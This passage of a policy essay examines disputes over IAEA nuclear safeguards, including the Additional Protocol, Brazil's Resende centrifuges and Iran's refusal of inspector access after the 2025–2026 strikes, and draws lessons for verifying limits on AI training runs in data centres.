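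Most of its complaints are about scope. The group wants a clear line between legal obligations and voluntary confidence-building measures, and insists that "such voluntary undertakings shall not be turned into legal safeguards obligations". The worry is reasonable, because a government that voluntarily shows inspectors something extra may find the following year that they expect it and that refusing looks suspicious. Governments that see this happen will volunteer less. The same could happen with AI, where countries may well try verification voluntarily before they sign any agreement.

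The group also warns the IAEA against acting *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. It wants the agency to keep its technical character, its reports to be factual, and any case of non-compliance to start from inspectors' own reports. Who decides whether the agency has exceeded its powers depends on the dispute. A standard safeguards agreement sends disputes over interpretation to arbitrators, but it exempts the Board's findings that the agency cannot rule out diversion. A state contesting such a finding, the most serious accusation it can face, has to persuade the Board, the same political body that made it.

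A companion paper, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties' *Verification* (2025), starts from the wording of Article III, under which states accept safeguards "for the exclusive purpose of verification" of their treaty obligations. That phrase limits what inspectors may look for. It also supports the secrecy claim, because information collected for one purpose should not be used for another.

The safeguards paper refers to "undesirable incidents of leaks". The non-aligned group says that the IAEA is the only organization that receives such sensitive information about its members' nuclear facilities, and that nobody should get it without the agency's authorization. The concern extends beyond the non-aligned states, as the IAEA's General Conference urged the Director General in 2017 to exercise "the highest vigilance" in protecting classified safeguards information.

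The last complaint is that some governments use safeguards to hold back peaceful nuclear programs. The group can quote Article III's rule against hampering development, but its paper gives no example of an inspection that did so. Its other demands suggest that the real grievance is with exporters. For example, the group asks suppliers to drop all restrictions on nuclear trade with NPT parties that have comprehensive safeguards agreements.

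The development complaint would be stronger against an AI agreement that limited training, because the limit would restrict the technology itself, whereas nuclear safeguards allow a country to build as many reactors as it can afford.

### Whether the Additional Protocol is really optional

The longest dispute over scope is about the Additional Protocol. The legal question is whether the protocol gave the agency a new power to look for undeclared material or the agency already had that power.

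The IAEA's General Conference holds that inspections under a comprehensive safeguards agreement should verify the "correctness and completeness" of a state's declarations, where completeness means that the state has left nothing out. On this reading, a state with such an agreement has already accepted a search for undeclared material, and the Additional Protocol only gives inspectors better tools. Non-aligned states reply that the agency would not have needed a protocol if it already had the authority to search.

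The history partly supports each side. After inspectors missed secret programs in Iraq and North Korea, the agency began a reform called Program 93+2. Its staff separated the measures that existing agreements allowed from those that needed new legal authority, which went into the Additional Protocol. According to NTI (2021), an American research organization, the agency negotiates each protocol separately with each state, though the main elements stay the same. The agency therefore had a duty to check for undeclared material but had to ask states for some of the access it needed. An AI agreement that required inspectors to detect secret training runs without specifying where they could look would invite the same dispute.

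Several governments later tried to make the protocol compulsory. The 2010 Review Conference did not endorse their proposals and only encouraged states to join, as Hibbs recounts in *The IAEA Additional Protocol after the 2010 NPT Review*. The General Conference has since settled on a compromise that applies the *Wimbledon* court's reasoning to inspection. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023(4) Cooperation with the IAEA* (2023) quotes it as saying that concluding a protocol is "the sovereign decision of any State", but that a protocol is a legal obligation once in force.

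Non-aligned states differ on the protocol. The Hiroshima report lists Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates among 19 countries that regard it as an integral part of the safeguards system. South Africa wants every state to join but would keep the decision voluntary.

A legally voluntary measure can also become compulsory in practice if nobody will trade with a state that declines it. *Stronger International Safeguards as a Condition of Supply to Nuclear Energy Programs* (Bowen, 2021) describes how the Nuclear Suppliers Group has discussed since at least 2005 whether to make the protocol a condition of nuclear exports. The group decides by consensus, but two of its 48 members, Argentina and Brazil, run power reactors without having signed a protocol. Some members also supply countries without one, as China does by selling reactors to Pakistan. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement argue that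 the requirement would violate the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV. By August 2021 the group had agreed on a rule only for enrichment and reprocessing technology, and that rule accepts a regional inspection arrangement in place of the protocol.

Saudi Arabia is the latest test. It recently gave up its small quantities protocol, which had suspended most routine safeguards, but it has not signed an Additional Protocol. In November 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* described a planned nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States that does not require Saudi Arabia to sign one. Inspectors could get access with as little as two hours' notice if they were already on a site, or 24 hours otherwise, but only at the sites the agreement covers. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, called the terms "very satisfactory".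 He was then running for UN secretary-general and needed the United States not to oppose him.

The deal still needs approval from American lawmakers. The Saudi crown prince has said that his country will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does. If the United States does not insist on the protocol even in this case, it can hardly tell other states that the protocol is compulsory. Because the protocol is voluntary, a state with a powerful partner can negotiate a smaller version.

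### Brazil and the hidden centrifuges

Brazil is not a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, but it has resisted the Additional Protocol more openly than most members. Since the early 1990s, however, Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear facilities through a joint agency, ABACC, and the IAEA inspects them as well. Brazil argues that this arrangement substitutes for the protocol.

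Hibbs reported in early 2012 that Brazil's official objection to the protocol was that the five nuclear-weapon states had failed to disarm. Brazil's defense policy ruled out any further commitments on safeguards until those states made progress. This is an argument about discrimination, and a country could make it without objecting to anything in the protocol itself.

Hibbs also describes less public motives for the opposition, which came mainly from the defense ministry and the armed forces. Brazilian commentators thought the protocol would hinder plans for a nuclear-powered navy, and the government may have feared an embarrassing negotiation over old nuclear waste. Some officers privately wanted to keep the option of building a weapon. Hibbs thinks Argentina might have signed, but not without Brazil. The naval program is still under discussion; UNODA lists a March 2026 working paper on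 how it fits with NPT safeguards.

Brazil made the secrecy claim most clearly in 2004, at its new enrichment plant in Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. Such plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs if the operator enriches the uranium further. Brazil put up panels to hide its centrifuges from IAEA inspectors, saying that its navy had developed the design and that it was a valuable industrial secret. After months of talks, the two sides agreed late that year that inspectors could see the pipes and valves around the centrifuges but not the centrifuges.

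The compromise was possible because uranium does not disappear. If $F$ is the mass of uranium that goes into the plant, $P$ the enriched product and $W$ the waste, and each $x$ is the share of uranium-235 in that stream, then over a period in which the plant's own inventory does not change:

$$F = P + W \qquad\text{and}\qquad F x_F = P x_P + W x_W$$

For example, 9 tons of natural uranium, with 0.711% uranium-235, yields about 1 ton of fuel at 4% and 8 tons of waste at 0.3%. An inspector can weigh and sample the containers to check that the total uranium and the uranium-235 both balance, without seeing a centrifuge. If some product is missing, the figures will not add up.

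The equations cannot detect uranium that an operator brings in without recording it, enriches and takes away, because the recorded amounts would still balance. Inspectors therefore needed to see the pipes, where a hidden connection would be. Brazil had a good case for hiding the inside of its machines but a poor one for hiding the pipes, and the settlement more or less allowed the first and not the second.

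### Planning inspections country by country

The other big dispute over scope concerns the State-level concept, the IAEA's practice of planning inspections for a country as a whole. The agency used to decide how much to inspect a facility based mainly on its type and the amount of nuclear material there. A reactor got much the same inspections whichever country it was in, and countries with large civil programs, such as Canada and Japan, took up much of the inspectors' time.

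The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains the current procedure. Agency staff identify the routes by which a country could get material for a weapon, including diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one. They estimate whether each route would take up to two years, two to five years, or five years or more. Short routes and those involving the most sensitive material get more checks. The staff then choose among the measures the country's agreement already allows and decide how often to use them.

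When the agency began to extend this approach in the early 2010s, Russia and several non-aligned governments objected. They feared that inspections would come to depend on the staff's opinions or on intelligence from rival countries instead of measured quantities of material. The agency issued long explanations in 2013 and 2014. The 2025 working paper still calls for close consultation with the state and its agreement to practical arrangements in the field.

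The agency replies that the procedure doesn't change anyone's rights or obligations. Its plans vary with each country's technical capability, the type of agreement in force and the conclusions the agency has already reached, which it says lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination". It has also standardized the estimates with help from experts in 13 countries, including Brazil and Russia. By mid-2025 it had applied its refined method to 45 states, almost all of which could expect no more field activities than before.

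Legally, this is a good answer to the scope claim, since a new way of choosing among agreed measures is not a new power. But a state consents to a long list of measures, and over the decades it gets used to inspectors using only some of them. If inspectors begin to use the rest, the state's officials will feel that someone has changed the deal, although the text is the same. Consultation helps, but the agency still decides, and its head of safeguards approves the plan.

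Capability is also an awkward basis for deciding how much to inspect a developing country. A state that trains good nuclear engineers reduces the time it would need to build a weapon, so it may attract more inspection even though it has done nothing wrong.

An AI inspectorate could plan inspections similarly, by estimating how quickly each country could start a forbidden training run with the chips, electricity and engineers it has. Most states outside the frontier would need a long time and could expect few visits. A state that hosted large foreign data centers could face many more, even if it had no AI developer of its own.

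### How many non-aligned states have accepted the protocol

The protocols a government signs, like its diplomats' speeches, are a measure of how much it objects to inspection. Comparing the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, updated to mid-2025, with the Non-Aligned Movement's list of 121 members shows that 81 of the 144 protocols then in force belonged to non-aligned states. Two more members, Guinea and Somalia, have since brought theirs into force, making at least 83 of 146. More than two-thirds of the movement has therefore accepted a measure that it takes care to describe as voluntary in its working papers.

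Non-aligned states do lag behind others in adopting IAEA safeguards. At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. The same comparison of lists gives 79 of 118 (67%) for the non-aligned states among them and 58 of 70 (83%) for the others.

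Many of these states gave up little by signing, because they have hardly any nuclear material to inspect. Hibbs noticed that most of the protocols that took effect in the early 2010s were in states without significant nuclear activities. Better evidence comes from non-aligned countries with something to inspect. Indonesia has had a protocol since 1999, South Africa since 2002 and the United Arab Emirates since 2010. India is also among the 83, but its protocol covers only its civil program.

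The holdouts include some of the countries where inspectors most want greater access. Egypt, which is getting reactors from Russia, has said it will not accept an Additional Protocol until Israel joins the NPT. Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021. Malaysia and Tunisia both signed protocols in 2005 but have never brought them into force.

A government can do something willingly and still insist that nobody may require it, so the movement's position isn't hypocritical. Some members go further and promote the protocol. Iraq, Mongolia and the United Arab Emirates joined the United States and many European countries in submitting *Strengthening the International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards*, a working paper for the NPT parties.

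Joining the protocol can also make routine inspections lighter. Rasheed, in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, reports that the agency has concluded for four years running that all nuclear material in the Emirates remains in peaceful use. The agency can draw this conclusion only where it has the protocol's wider access, and it can then streamline its routine inspections.

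The main drawback of relying on consent is that it is slow. The hundredth protocol came into force in 2010, thirteen years after the Board approved the model text, and dozens of states still have none. AI develops faster than that, so negotiators who wanted wide access would have to include it in the original agreement, when governments are deciding whether to sign at all.

### The same protections in a data center

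Nuclear agreements contain several protections that address complaints about scope and secrecy. These protections would work unevenly in a data center, which may hold two kinds of secret. The first is model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them has effectively copied the model. The second is customer data, such as hospital records, bank transactions or a ministry's files.

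The IAEA gives each state the names of the inspectors it proposes to send, and the state can reject them. Under an Additional Protocol, an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months. If a state rejects so many inspectors that inspections suffer, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. In 2023, Iran used its power over individual inspectors to bar several of the agency's most experienced.

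With AI, a government might reasonably refuse an engineer who had just left a competitor of the data center's operator, or someone it suspected of working for a foreign intelligence service. Most people who can tell what thousands of chips are doing work for a small number of companies, many of them American or Chinese. States would therefore have more good reasons to refuse an inspector, and the inspectorate would find it harder to send a replacement. Training inspectors from states outside the frontier would help with both problems, if it started years before the first inspection.

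The Chemical Weapons Convention lists ways to shield sensitive items from international inspectors, a practice called managed access. A site may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let inspectors pick a number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all.

Logging off the computers in a chemical plant hides some records but leaves the tanks and pipes in view, while in a data center it hides nearly everything except the hardware. Inspectors could still count chips, check serial numbers and read power meters. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the site and the limit they are checking. Even at full peak for 100 days, 10,000 H100 chips could perform no more than about $8.64 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If an agreement capped training runs at $10^{26}$ FLOP, an inspector could rule out a violation at this site over those 100 days without seeing any files. If the cap were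 $10^{25}$, the same chips could reach it in under twelve days, so the inspector would have to learn what the chips had been doing to rule out a violation.

At Resende, inspectors could track the uranium. The closest equivalent in AI verification is chip time. The operator would declare every job, and the declared hours would have to add up to the total the chips had available. But an hour of forbidden training uses as much chip time as an hour of work for a hospital, so the totals would match even if the operator had mislabeled the job. A blanket exemption for customers' work would therefore be a serious loophole.

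A sealed machine inside the building could avoid this by rerunning a random sample of the declared work and reporting only whether the results matched. The operator would have to trust that the machine did not leak weights or customer data, and the inspectors would have to trust that the operator had not tampered with it. Building a machine that meets both conditions is a much harder engineering problem than putting a panel in front of a centrifuge.

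The secrecy claim covers only information that has no bearing on compliance. The contents of a hospital's records never bear on whether someone broke a training limit, but model weights sometimes do, since they are the product of the training that the agreement restricts. But inspectors might not need to read the weights. An operator could give them a hash, a short code that is computed from the weights file and changes if anyone alters the file. They could use the hash later to check whether they were looking at the same model.

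**Confidentiality.** A standard safeguards agreement lets a state keep its most sensitive design information on its own premises and have inspectors examine it there. A similar rule for weights and computer logs would be more valuable than it is for reactors. Someone who steals the drawings of an enrichment plant still needs years to build it, whereas someone who steals weights can use the model as soon as they have enough chips to run it, and the inspectorate could not undo the leak. Many governments and companies would probably refuse to let weights leave the building, so it would be hard to get states to sign an agreement that required it.

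Article III's rule against hampering development would also need a practical version. A data center earns money by running all the time, and a small country may have only one large site on which its banks and ministries depend. Meters that work while the machines are running would disrupt such a country much less than visits that require a shutdown. An agreement could also cap the hours of interruption per year, so a government would know before signing how much disruption it was accepting.

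## Double standards: Iran's argument against IAEA access demands

A double standard is the unequal application of a rule that may itself be fair, whereas discrimination lies in the rule or its effects. If a town sets one speed limit for every driver but its police stop only cars with foreign plates, the foreign drivers have grounds to object to the policing but not to the limit. To prove a double standard, a state has to show that the same rule covers two cases, that the cases are alike in the respects that matter, and that the authority treated them differently.

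Iran has accused the IAEA of bias since the 1980s. Since June 2025 it has used the charge to justify keeping inspectors away from nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed. Iranian officials complain that Israel escapes inspection, that the IAEA Board was more lenient with other NPT parties that failed to report nuclear work, and that the agency did not condemn attacks on sites it was inspecting. A government could have a duty to admit inspectors even if all these complaints were correct, and the complaints could win it sympathy whether or not they were.

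### From hidden plants to missing uranium

In August 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran later admitted to the IAEA that it had been developing enrichment centrifuges for 18 years. The agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when Iran refused, as the Arms Control Association recounts.

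Building Natanz in secret did not itself violate Iran's safeguards agreement. The original version of Code 3.1, a clause in the technical arrangements that accompany a safeguards agreement, did not require a state to submit a new plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. Iran broke its agreement by importing uranium without declaring it and by experimenting with it.

In the early 1990s the IAEA changed Code 3.1 so that a state must report a plant as soon as it decides to build one. Iran accepted the new version in 2003 but abandoned it in 2007, saying its parliament had never ratified it. In September 2009 Iran disclosed a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, that was already well under construction. It accepted the new version again under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped applying it in February 2021. In a June 2026 resolution, the IAEA Board insisted that the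 new version is still binding and that Iran cannot amend or suspend its safeguards agreement on its own.

The non-compliance finding of 12 June 2025 concerned nuclear work from many years earlier. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, explains that samples inspectors took at three sites in 2019 and 2020 contained traces of nuclear activities that Iran had abandoned in the early 2000s. The inspectors did not find Iran's explanations technically credible. Rauf, a former IAEA official, adds that the agency had no credible sign of a current weapons program. The Board nevertheless found that Iran's failure to cooperate amounted to non-compliance.

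Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency stopped inspecting when the attacks began and withdrew its staff by the end of the month. Iran then passed a law that let its Supreme National Security Council withhold cooperation until certain security conditions were met.

On 9 September 2025, in Cairo, Iran and the IAEA agreed on arrangements for resuming inspections, including at the damaged plants. But they set no timetable, which Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) attributes to Iran's distrust of the agency. Later that month Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had suspended, and Iran reduced its cooperation again. By November, according to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones.

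The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. An interim deal in June provided for IAEA supervision while Iran diluted its enriched uranium. Yamaguchi and Gambrell (2026), in *Dispute over nuclear inspections*, report that within a week IAEA Director General Grossi was promising visits to the enrichment sites, while an Iranian deputy foreign minister insisted that a final agreement had to come first. The negotiators missed their August deadline, and by September the two countries were exchanging strikes again.

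Inspectors' access has since shrunk further. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the November Board meeting were at the Bushehr power plant. On 7 December 2026, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and Iran's leader had not authorized talks, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV in *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

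The most urgent question for inspectors is what happened to 440.9 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60% before the strikes. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235. The IAEA's yardstick for one weapon is 25 kg of uranium-235, and

$$440.9\ \text{kg} \times 0.60 \approx 265\ \text{kg}, \qquad \frac{265}{25} \approx 10.6$$

The stock is therefore enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriches it further. The agency believes more than 200 kg of it is at a single site, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Rauf estimates the whole stock could fit in as few as 16 cylinders, each about a meter long.

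Inspectors normally track such material with seals, cameras and frequent visits. They have had none of these at the bombed sites for a year and a half, so they would have to find the uranium and measure it again.

### Israel's position outside the NPT

Israel has never joined the NPT. It belongs to the IAEA and admits inspectors to a small research reactor at Soreq under an older type of agreement that covers only specified items. It does not admit them to its reactor at Dimona, where most analysts believe it made plutonium for nuclear weapons. Israel neither confirms nor denies having such weapons.

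Iran is right that inspectors do not see the most important nuclear site in Israel. But this is not a double standard by the IAEA, which can inspect only what a state has agreed to open. Iran accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material in 1974, and Israel never has. Iran also gained benefits in return for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including a recognized right to peaceful nuclear technology and its neighbors' promises not to acquire nuclear weapons.

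Iran could answer that this rewards Israel for staying out of the NPT. That objection is serious, and many Arab governments share it. Like India's, it is an objection to the treaty's rules, not to how inspectors apply them. A state that finds the rules intolerable may withdraw on three months' notice. Iran has threatened to do so but remains a party.

Iran has a better comparison in the Security Council's treatment of Israel. In 1981, after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, the Council condemned the attack in Resolution 487 and called on Israel to put its nuclear facilities under safeguards. Israel did not comply, and the Council never penalized it. When Iran ignored the Council's demands in 2006, the Council imposed sanctions within months.

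The Security Council chose to make its demands on Iran legally binding but not its call on Israel, and any attempt to toughen that call would have faced an American veto. This looks much more like a double standard than anything the IAEA did. Iran's quarrel over Israel is with the Council's permanent members, and shutting out inspectors does little to settle it.

### South Korea, Egypt and the meaning of non-compliance

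The comparison with other NPT parties is harder for the agency's defenders, since South Korea and Egypt had accepted the same obligations as Iran. While the Board was deciding what to do about Iran, it emerged that both countries had done undeclared nuclear work. The Director General's reports from those years provide most of the details.

| | South Korea, 2004 | Egypt, 2005 | Iran, 2003–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
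| Undeclared acts | Enriched about 0.2 g of uranium in 2000, to 10% on average and 77% at most; separated about 0.7 g of plutonium in 1982 | Kept uranium it had not reported; irradiated small samples of uranium and thorium between 1990 and 2003 | Imported 1.8 tons of uranium compounds; tested centrifuges and lasers with undeclared uranium; separated less than a gram of plutonium |
| Disclosure | Told the agency itself, though inspectors had already asked about the laser work | Explained the work after inspectors noticed it in published papers | Admitted the work in stages, after exiles had revealed two sites |
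| Cooperation | Refused early requests to visit the laser laboratory, then opened its sites and records | Gave access and corrected its reports | Gave access to many sites but changed its account several times |
| Board response | Expressed serious concern; made no finding of non-compliance | Made no finding of non-compliance | Found non-compliance, then reported Iran to the Security Council |

Iran has a point if only the products are compared. South Korean scientists had enriched uranium to a higher level than Iran had by then and separated more plutonium. The amounts were tiny, since 0.2 g of uranium enriched to 10% contains about a millionth of the uranium-235 in the IAEA's benchmark for one weapon. But Iran's experiments had not produced enough for a weapon either.

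Two differences do support the Board's position. South Korea and Egypt had done scattered experiments, while Iran was building a plant for about 50,000 centrifuges after nearly two decades of secret development. South Korea and Egypt also answered most of the inspectors' questions within months, and Iran did not. By 2008 the agency had concluded that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

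These are good reasons to respond differently to the three countries, but weaker reasons for saying that only one of them had failed to comply. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, cites the agency's glossary, which defines non-compliance as a state's violation of its obligations under its safeguards agreement. The glossary has no legal force and postdates the cases, but all three countries would fit the definition. Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the agency's safeguards department when the Board considered South Korea's case, later criticized the Board for making no finding against either South Korea or Egypt.

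The Board seems to have decided how severe it wanted to be and then chosen the label to match. It had little reason to do otherwise, because a finding of non-compliance obliges it to report the state to the Security Council. If the Board thinks a case is too minor for the Council, it can avoid the report only by withholding the finding or by delaying.

Iran's complaint is partly true, but it leaves out the leniency Iran received. In November 2003 the Board deplored Iran's breaches but made no finding of non-compliance, which gave European governments almost two years to negotiate. The UK government (2026) called reporting to the Security Council mandatory, then listed the times the Board had postponed it, starting in June 2025.

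Favoritism toward American allies does not explain the pattern very well either. South Korea is a US ally, but Egypt is a leading member of the Non-Aligned Movement and one of the most persistent critics of Israel's nuclear program. Egypt's treatment suggests that the Board was generally reluctant to punish small breaches by cooperative states. In any case, the comparison does little to help Iran today, because Iran has kept inspectors away from enough uranium for ten weapons and neither Egypt nor South Korea ever did that.

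### Attacks on sites under inspection

Iran's oldest complaint is about Iraqi air raids on its unfinished reactor at Bushehr. *Echoes of the Past* (Castelli, 2025) describes a letter that Reza Amrollahi, then Iran's nuclear chief, sent to the IAEA in April 1985, after the raids. Amrollahi wrote that the agency was either powerless to carry out its own resolutions or "strongly biased". Director General Hans Blix replied that he saw no grounds for a special Board meeting, because the reactor was incomplete and contained no nuclear material that could pose a danger.

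Four years earlier, the world had reacted very differently when Israel bombed Osirak, which was also not yet operating. Castelli notes that Israel struck outside an active war, while Iraq and Iran had been fighting since 1980. That may explain some of the difference in outrage, but it hardly makes a raid on a civilian reactor more acceptable, so Iran had reasonable grounds for its complaint in 1985.

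Iran's diplomats now say that the IAEA strongly condemned Russian attacks on Ukrainian nuclear plants but used milder language about the attacks on Iran. According to Chatham House, the agency says it condemned both equally.

The Director General's mandate limits what he may say. The IAEA Statute gives the agency work on safeguards, safety and peaceful uses, but no authority to rule on whether a government used force lawfully, which is a matter for the Security Council. When the new war began, Grossi told the Board that the agency had responded "in accordance with our mandate" by concentrating on possible radiological emergencies (IAEA, 2026).

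Within those limits he was fairly direct. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the bombing, he told the Board that nuclear facilities "must never be attacked, regardless of the context or circumstances". He also cited resolutions by the agency's General Conference that called such attacks a violation of international law. He did not condemn Israel or the United States by name, but he has also generally avoided saying which side fired at Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian plant that Russia occupies.

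The charge is stronger against the governments on the Board. In March 2022 they adopted a resolution deploring Russia's invasion and demanding that Russia stop all actions against Ukraine's nuclear sites. They adopted nothing comparable about the attacks on Iran. Castelli reports that Iran drafted a text for the General Conference in September 2025 strongly condemning the strikes. Iran withdrew it at the last minute, after Western diplomats said the United States had threatened to cut its funding for the agency.

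The two cases differ in the hazard they posed. Russian troops occupied a Ukrainian plant with six large reactors, where an accident could spread radiation across several countries. The strikes on Iran mainly hit enrichment plants and related facilities, where the hazard is more local and largely chemical. This difference justifies more frequent warnings about Ukraine, but not silence about whether the strikes on Iran were legal.

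Several Western leaders defended the attacks on Iran. Germany's chancellor said Israel was doing "the dirty work" for everyone, and NATO's secretary-general said the American strikes did not violate international law. Mukhatzhanova (2026), in *War in the Middle East*, takes the opposite view of the 2026 war, which the United States and Israel started without Security Council authorization while Iran and the United States were still negotiating.

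Iran's position is also inconsistent. In September 2026 it joined Russia and China in a statement that the dispute over its safeguards should remain a technical matter. In November, Eslami said that the agency could not demand access to the bombed sites unless it condemned the strikes, according to Webindia123's *IAEA cannot demand inspections of Iranian nuclear sites without condemning US-Israeli strikes* (2026). That condition would require the agency to judge who was at fault in a war before inspecting, which would make it much more political than the agency Iran objects to.

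### Whether any of this excuses refusing access

Iranian officials have kept changing their conditions for cooperation:

- In July 2025, President Masoud Pezeshkian said that cooperation depended on the agency's correcting its double standards, as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Urges UN Nuclear Watchdog to Drop 'Double Standards'*.
- In August 2026, Eslami wanted an approved procedure for inspecting sites in wartime, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).
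- In September 2026, Pezeshkian said Iran was willing to accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement.
- In November 2026, Eslami demanded that the IAEA condemn the strikes.

A real legal obstacle would not change so often. These look more like bargaining positions, though the point about wartime deserves a closer look.

The demand for a condemnation has the least legal support. Iran owes access under an agreement with the IAEA, and the IAEA did not bomb Iran. Treaty law sometimes lets a state suspend an agreement when the other side has seriously broken it, but no article of Iran's safeguards agreement obliges the agency to condemn anyone. Iran can pursue its claims against Israel and the United States without denying inspectors access.

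Iran's wartime argument is better. Najafi (2025), Iran's ambassador to the agency, argued in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* that the attacks had made normal verification at the damaged sites "legally impossible and materially impracticable". He said it was unsafe to send even Iranian technicians there, because the sites were probably contaminated and the attackers were threatening to return.

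His wording resembles the defense of *force majeure*, which excuses a state from an obligation when an irresistible event beyond its control makes compliance materially impossible. In June 2025 the defense clearly applied. The agency had pulled out its inspectors for safety, and Rauf lists unexploded bombs and toxic uranium compounds among the remaining hazards.

But *force majeure* excuses a state only while the obstacle lasts. Murphy quotes the United States, Britain, France and Germany telling the Board in November 2026 that, according to Grossi, no technical reason then prevented access. The four are not neutral, since the United States has bombed Iran and the other three brought back the UN sanctions against it. Renewed fighting could justify postponing a visit for days or weeks, but it is much harder to see how it could justify refusing every visit to every bombed site for 18 months,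 including during ceasefires.

Iran has an even weaker excuse for not reporting on its uranium, because writing a report doesn't require anyone to enter a damaged tunnel. Its agreement requires a special report without delay after any unusual incident that may have led to a loss of nuclear material. As the strikes began, Iran told the agency that it had taken "special measures" to protect its material and would explain them later. It therefore knew at least some of what it had to report.

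Iran fears that a report on the uranium's location could reach people who want to bomb it. Iran and the IAEA could reduce that risk, for example by letting a few inspectors read the document in Tehran without taking a copy. The danger justifies negotiating how Iran reports, but not refusing to report at all.

Iran has a fair grievance on one point. Under the IAEA Statute, the Board must call on a state to correct its non-compliance, which only makes sense if the state has time to do so. Iran had one day between the June 2025 finding and the first bombs. Mukhatzhanova thinks nobody can say with confidence whether Iran would have used more time to improve its cooperation. That counts against treating the finding as a failed last chance, but Iran has had many months since then to answer the original questions.

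### What other governments have accepted

Votes on the IAEA Board give a rough idea of whether Iran has convinced anyone.

| Board vote on Iran | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005, finding of non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006, report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2025, finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025, call for full compliance | 19 | 3 | 12 |
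| June 2026, demand for uranium accounts and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026, report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The strikes did not win Iran many votes. Russia and China voted no all four times in 2025 and 2026, joined by Burkina Faso in June 2025 and by Niger in the three later votes. Part of the Board changes every autumn, so small shifts between June and November 2025 may mean little. The June and September 2026 votes are easier to compare because the same countries were on the Board. Between those two votes, the count moved against Iran, with two more yes votes and two fewer abstentions.

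An abstention is hard to interpret. A government may think Iran should admit inspectors but still refuse to support a US-drafted text that does not mention American bombs. It may also want to avoid offending either side. Iran's attacks on neighboring countries during the 2026 war probably did not help its case, and American pressure may have changed some votes.

Iran has had more success on the narrower subject of the attacks. The Non-Aligned Movement condemned the strikes in June 2025. A month later, the leaders of BRICS, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa as well as Russia, China and Iran, also condemned them and expressed concern about attacks on safeguarded nuclear sites. China's delegate told the Board in September 2026 that the strikes were the root cause of the breakdown in cooperation, according to Global Times' *China opposes US-pushed IAEA resolution on Iran, calls for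 return to dialogue* (2026).

Other states have also refused to isolate Iran within the agency. The General Conference elected Iran to a seat on its General Committee in September 2026 over American objections, according to Press TV's *Iran wins IAEA General Committee seat* (2026). But sympathy for Iran does not always extend to the comparison with Israel. In 2009 the General Conference voted 49 to 45 for a resolution calling on Israel to join the NPT and open its facilities. When Arab states tried again in 2015, they lost 61 to 43.

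Many governments accept that attacking inspected sites is wrong and still want Iran to readmit inspectors. Delegates were divided in the same way at the 2026 NPT Review Conference, which failed while they argued over how to mention Iran. A state that complains about double standards can win sympathy and abstentions but still not get an exemption.

### Comparable cases and published criteria

The IAEA Board would have had less difficulty with South Korea and Egypt if it had announced in advance how it would tell a minor breach from a serious one. It could have listed the factors: how much material was involved, how close it was to use in a weapon, how long the concealment lasted, whether the state came forward voluntarily, and how fully it answered questions. Governments could still have argued about Iran, but the dispute would have been about facts that outsiders could check.

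An AI inspectorate would soon face the same problem. Suppose an agreement caps training runs at $10^{26}$ FLOP. An American company exceeds the cap by 5% through a planning error and reports it the next day. A state outside the frontier exceeds it by the same amount, and inspectors discover this a year later from power records. Treating the second case more severely would be fair, because only the American company reported its breach. But if the inspectorate had never published that distinction, the state would see only that an American company had been treated more leniently.

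Published criteria have two drawbacks. A state that knows what counts as minor can keep its breaches just below the threshold, and a rule that makes every breach a formal violation may discourage honest reports. An inspectorate could address the second by separating the finding from the penalty, which the IAEA Statute does not do cleanly. It would record every breach in the same terms, whoever committed it, and then give credit for early disclosure. It would also publish its reasons and compare each decision with earlier ones.

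The people who make the technical findings should also be separate from those who decide how to respond to them. Alvira argues that Iran unfairly blames the IAEA's technical staff for the decisions of a political Board. She is right that the two have different jobs, but Grossi reports to that Board, and most people outside Vienna see a single agency. The separation would protect an inspectorate's staff only if outsiders could see it, for instance if the inspectors' factual report were published before any government voted on it.

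### Declaring a site that someone may bomb

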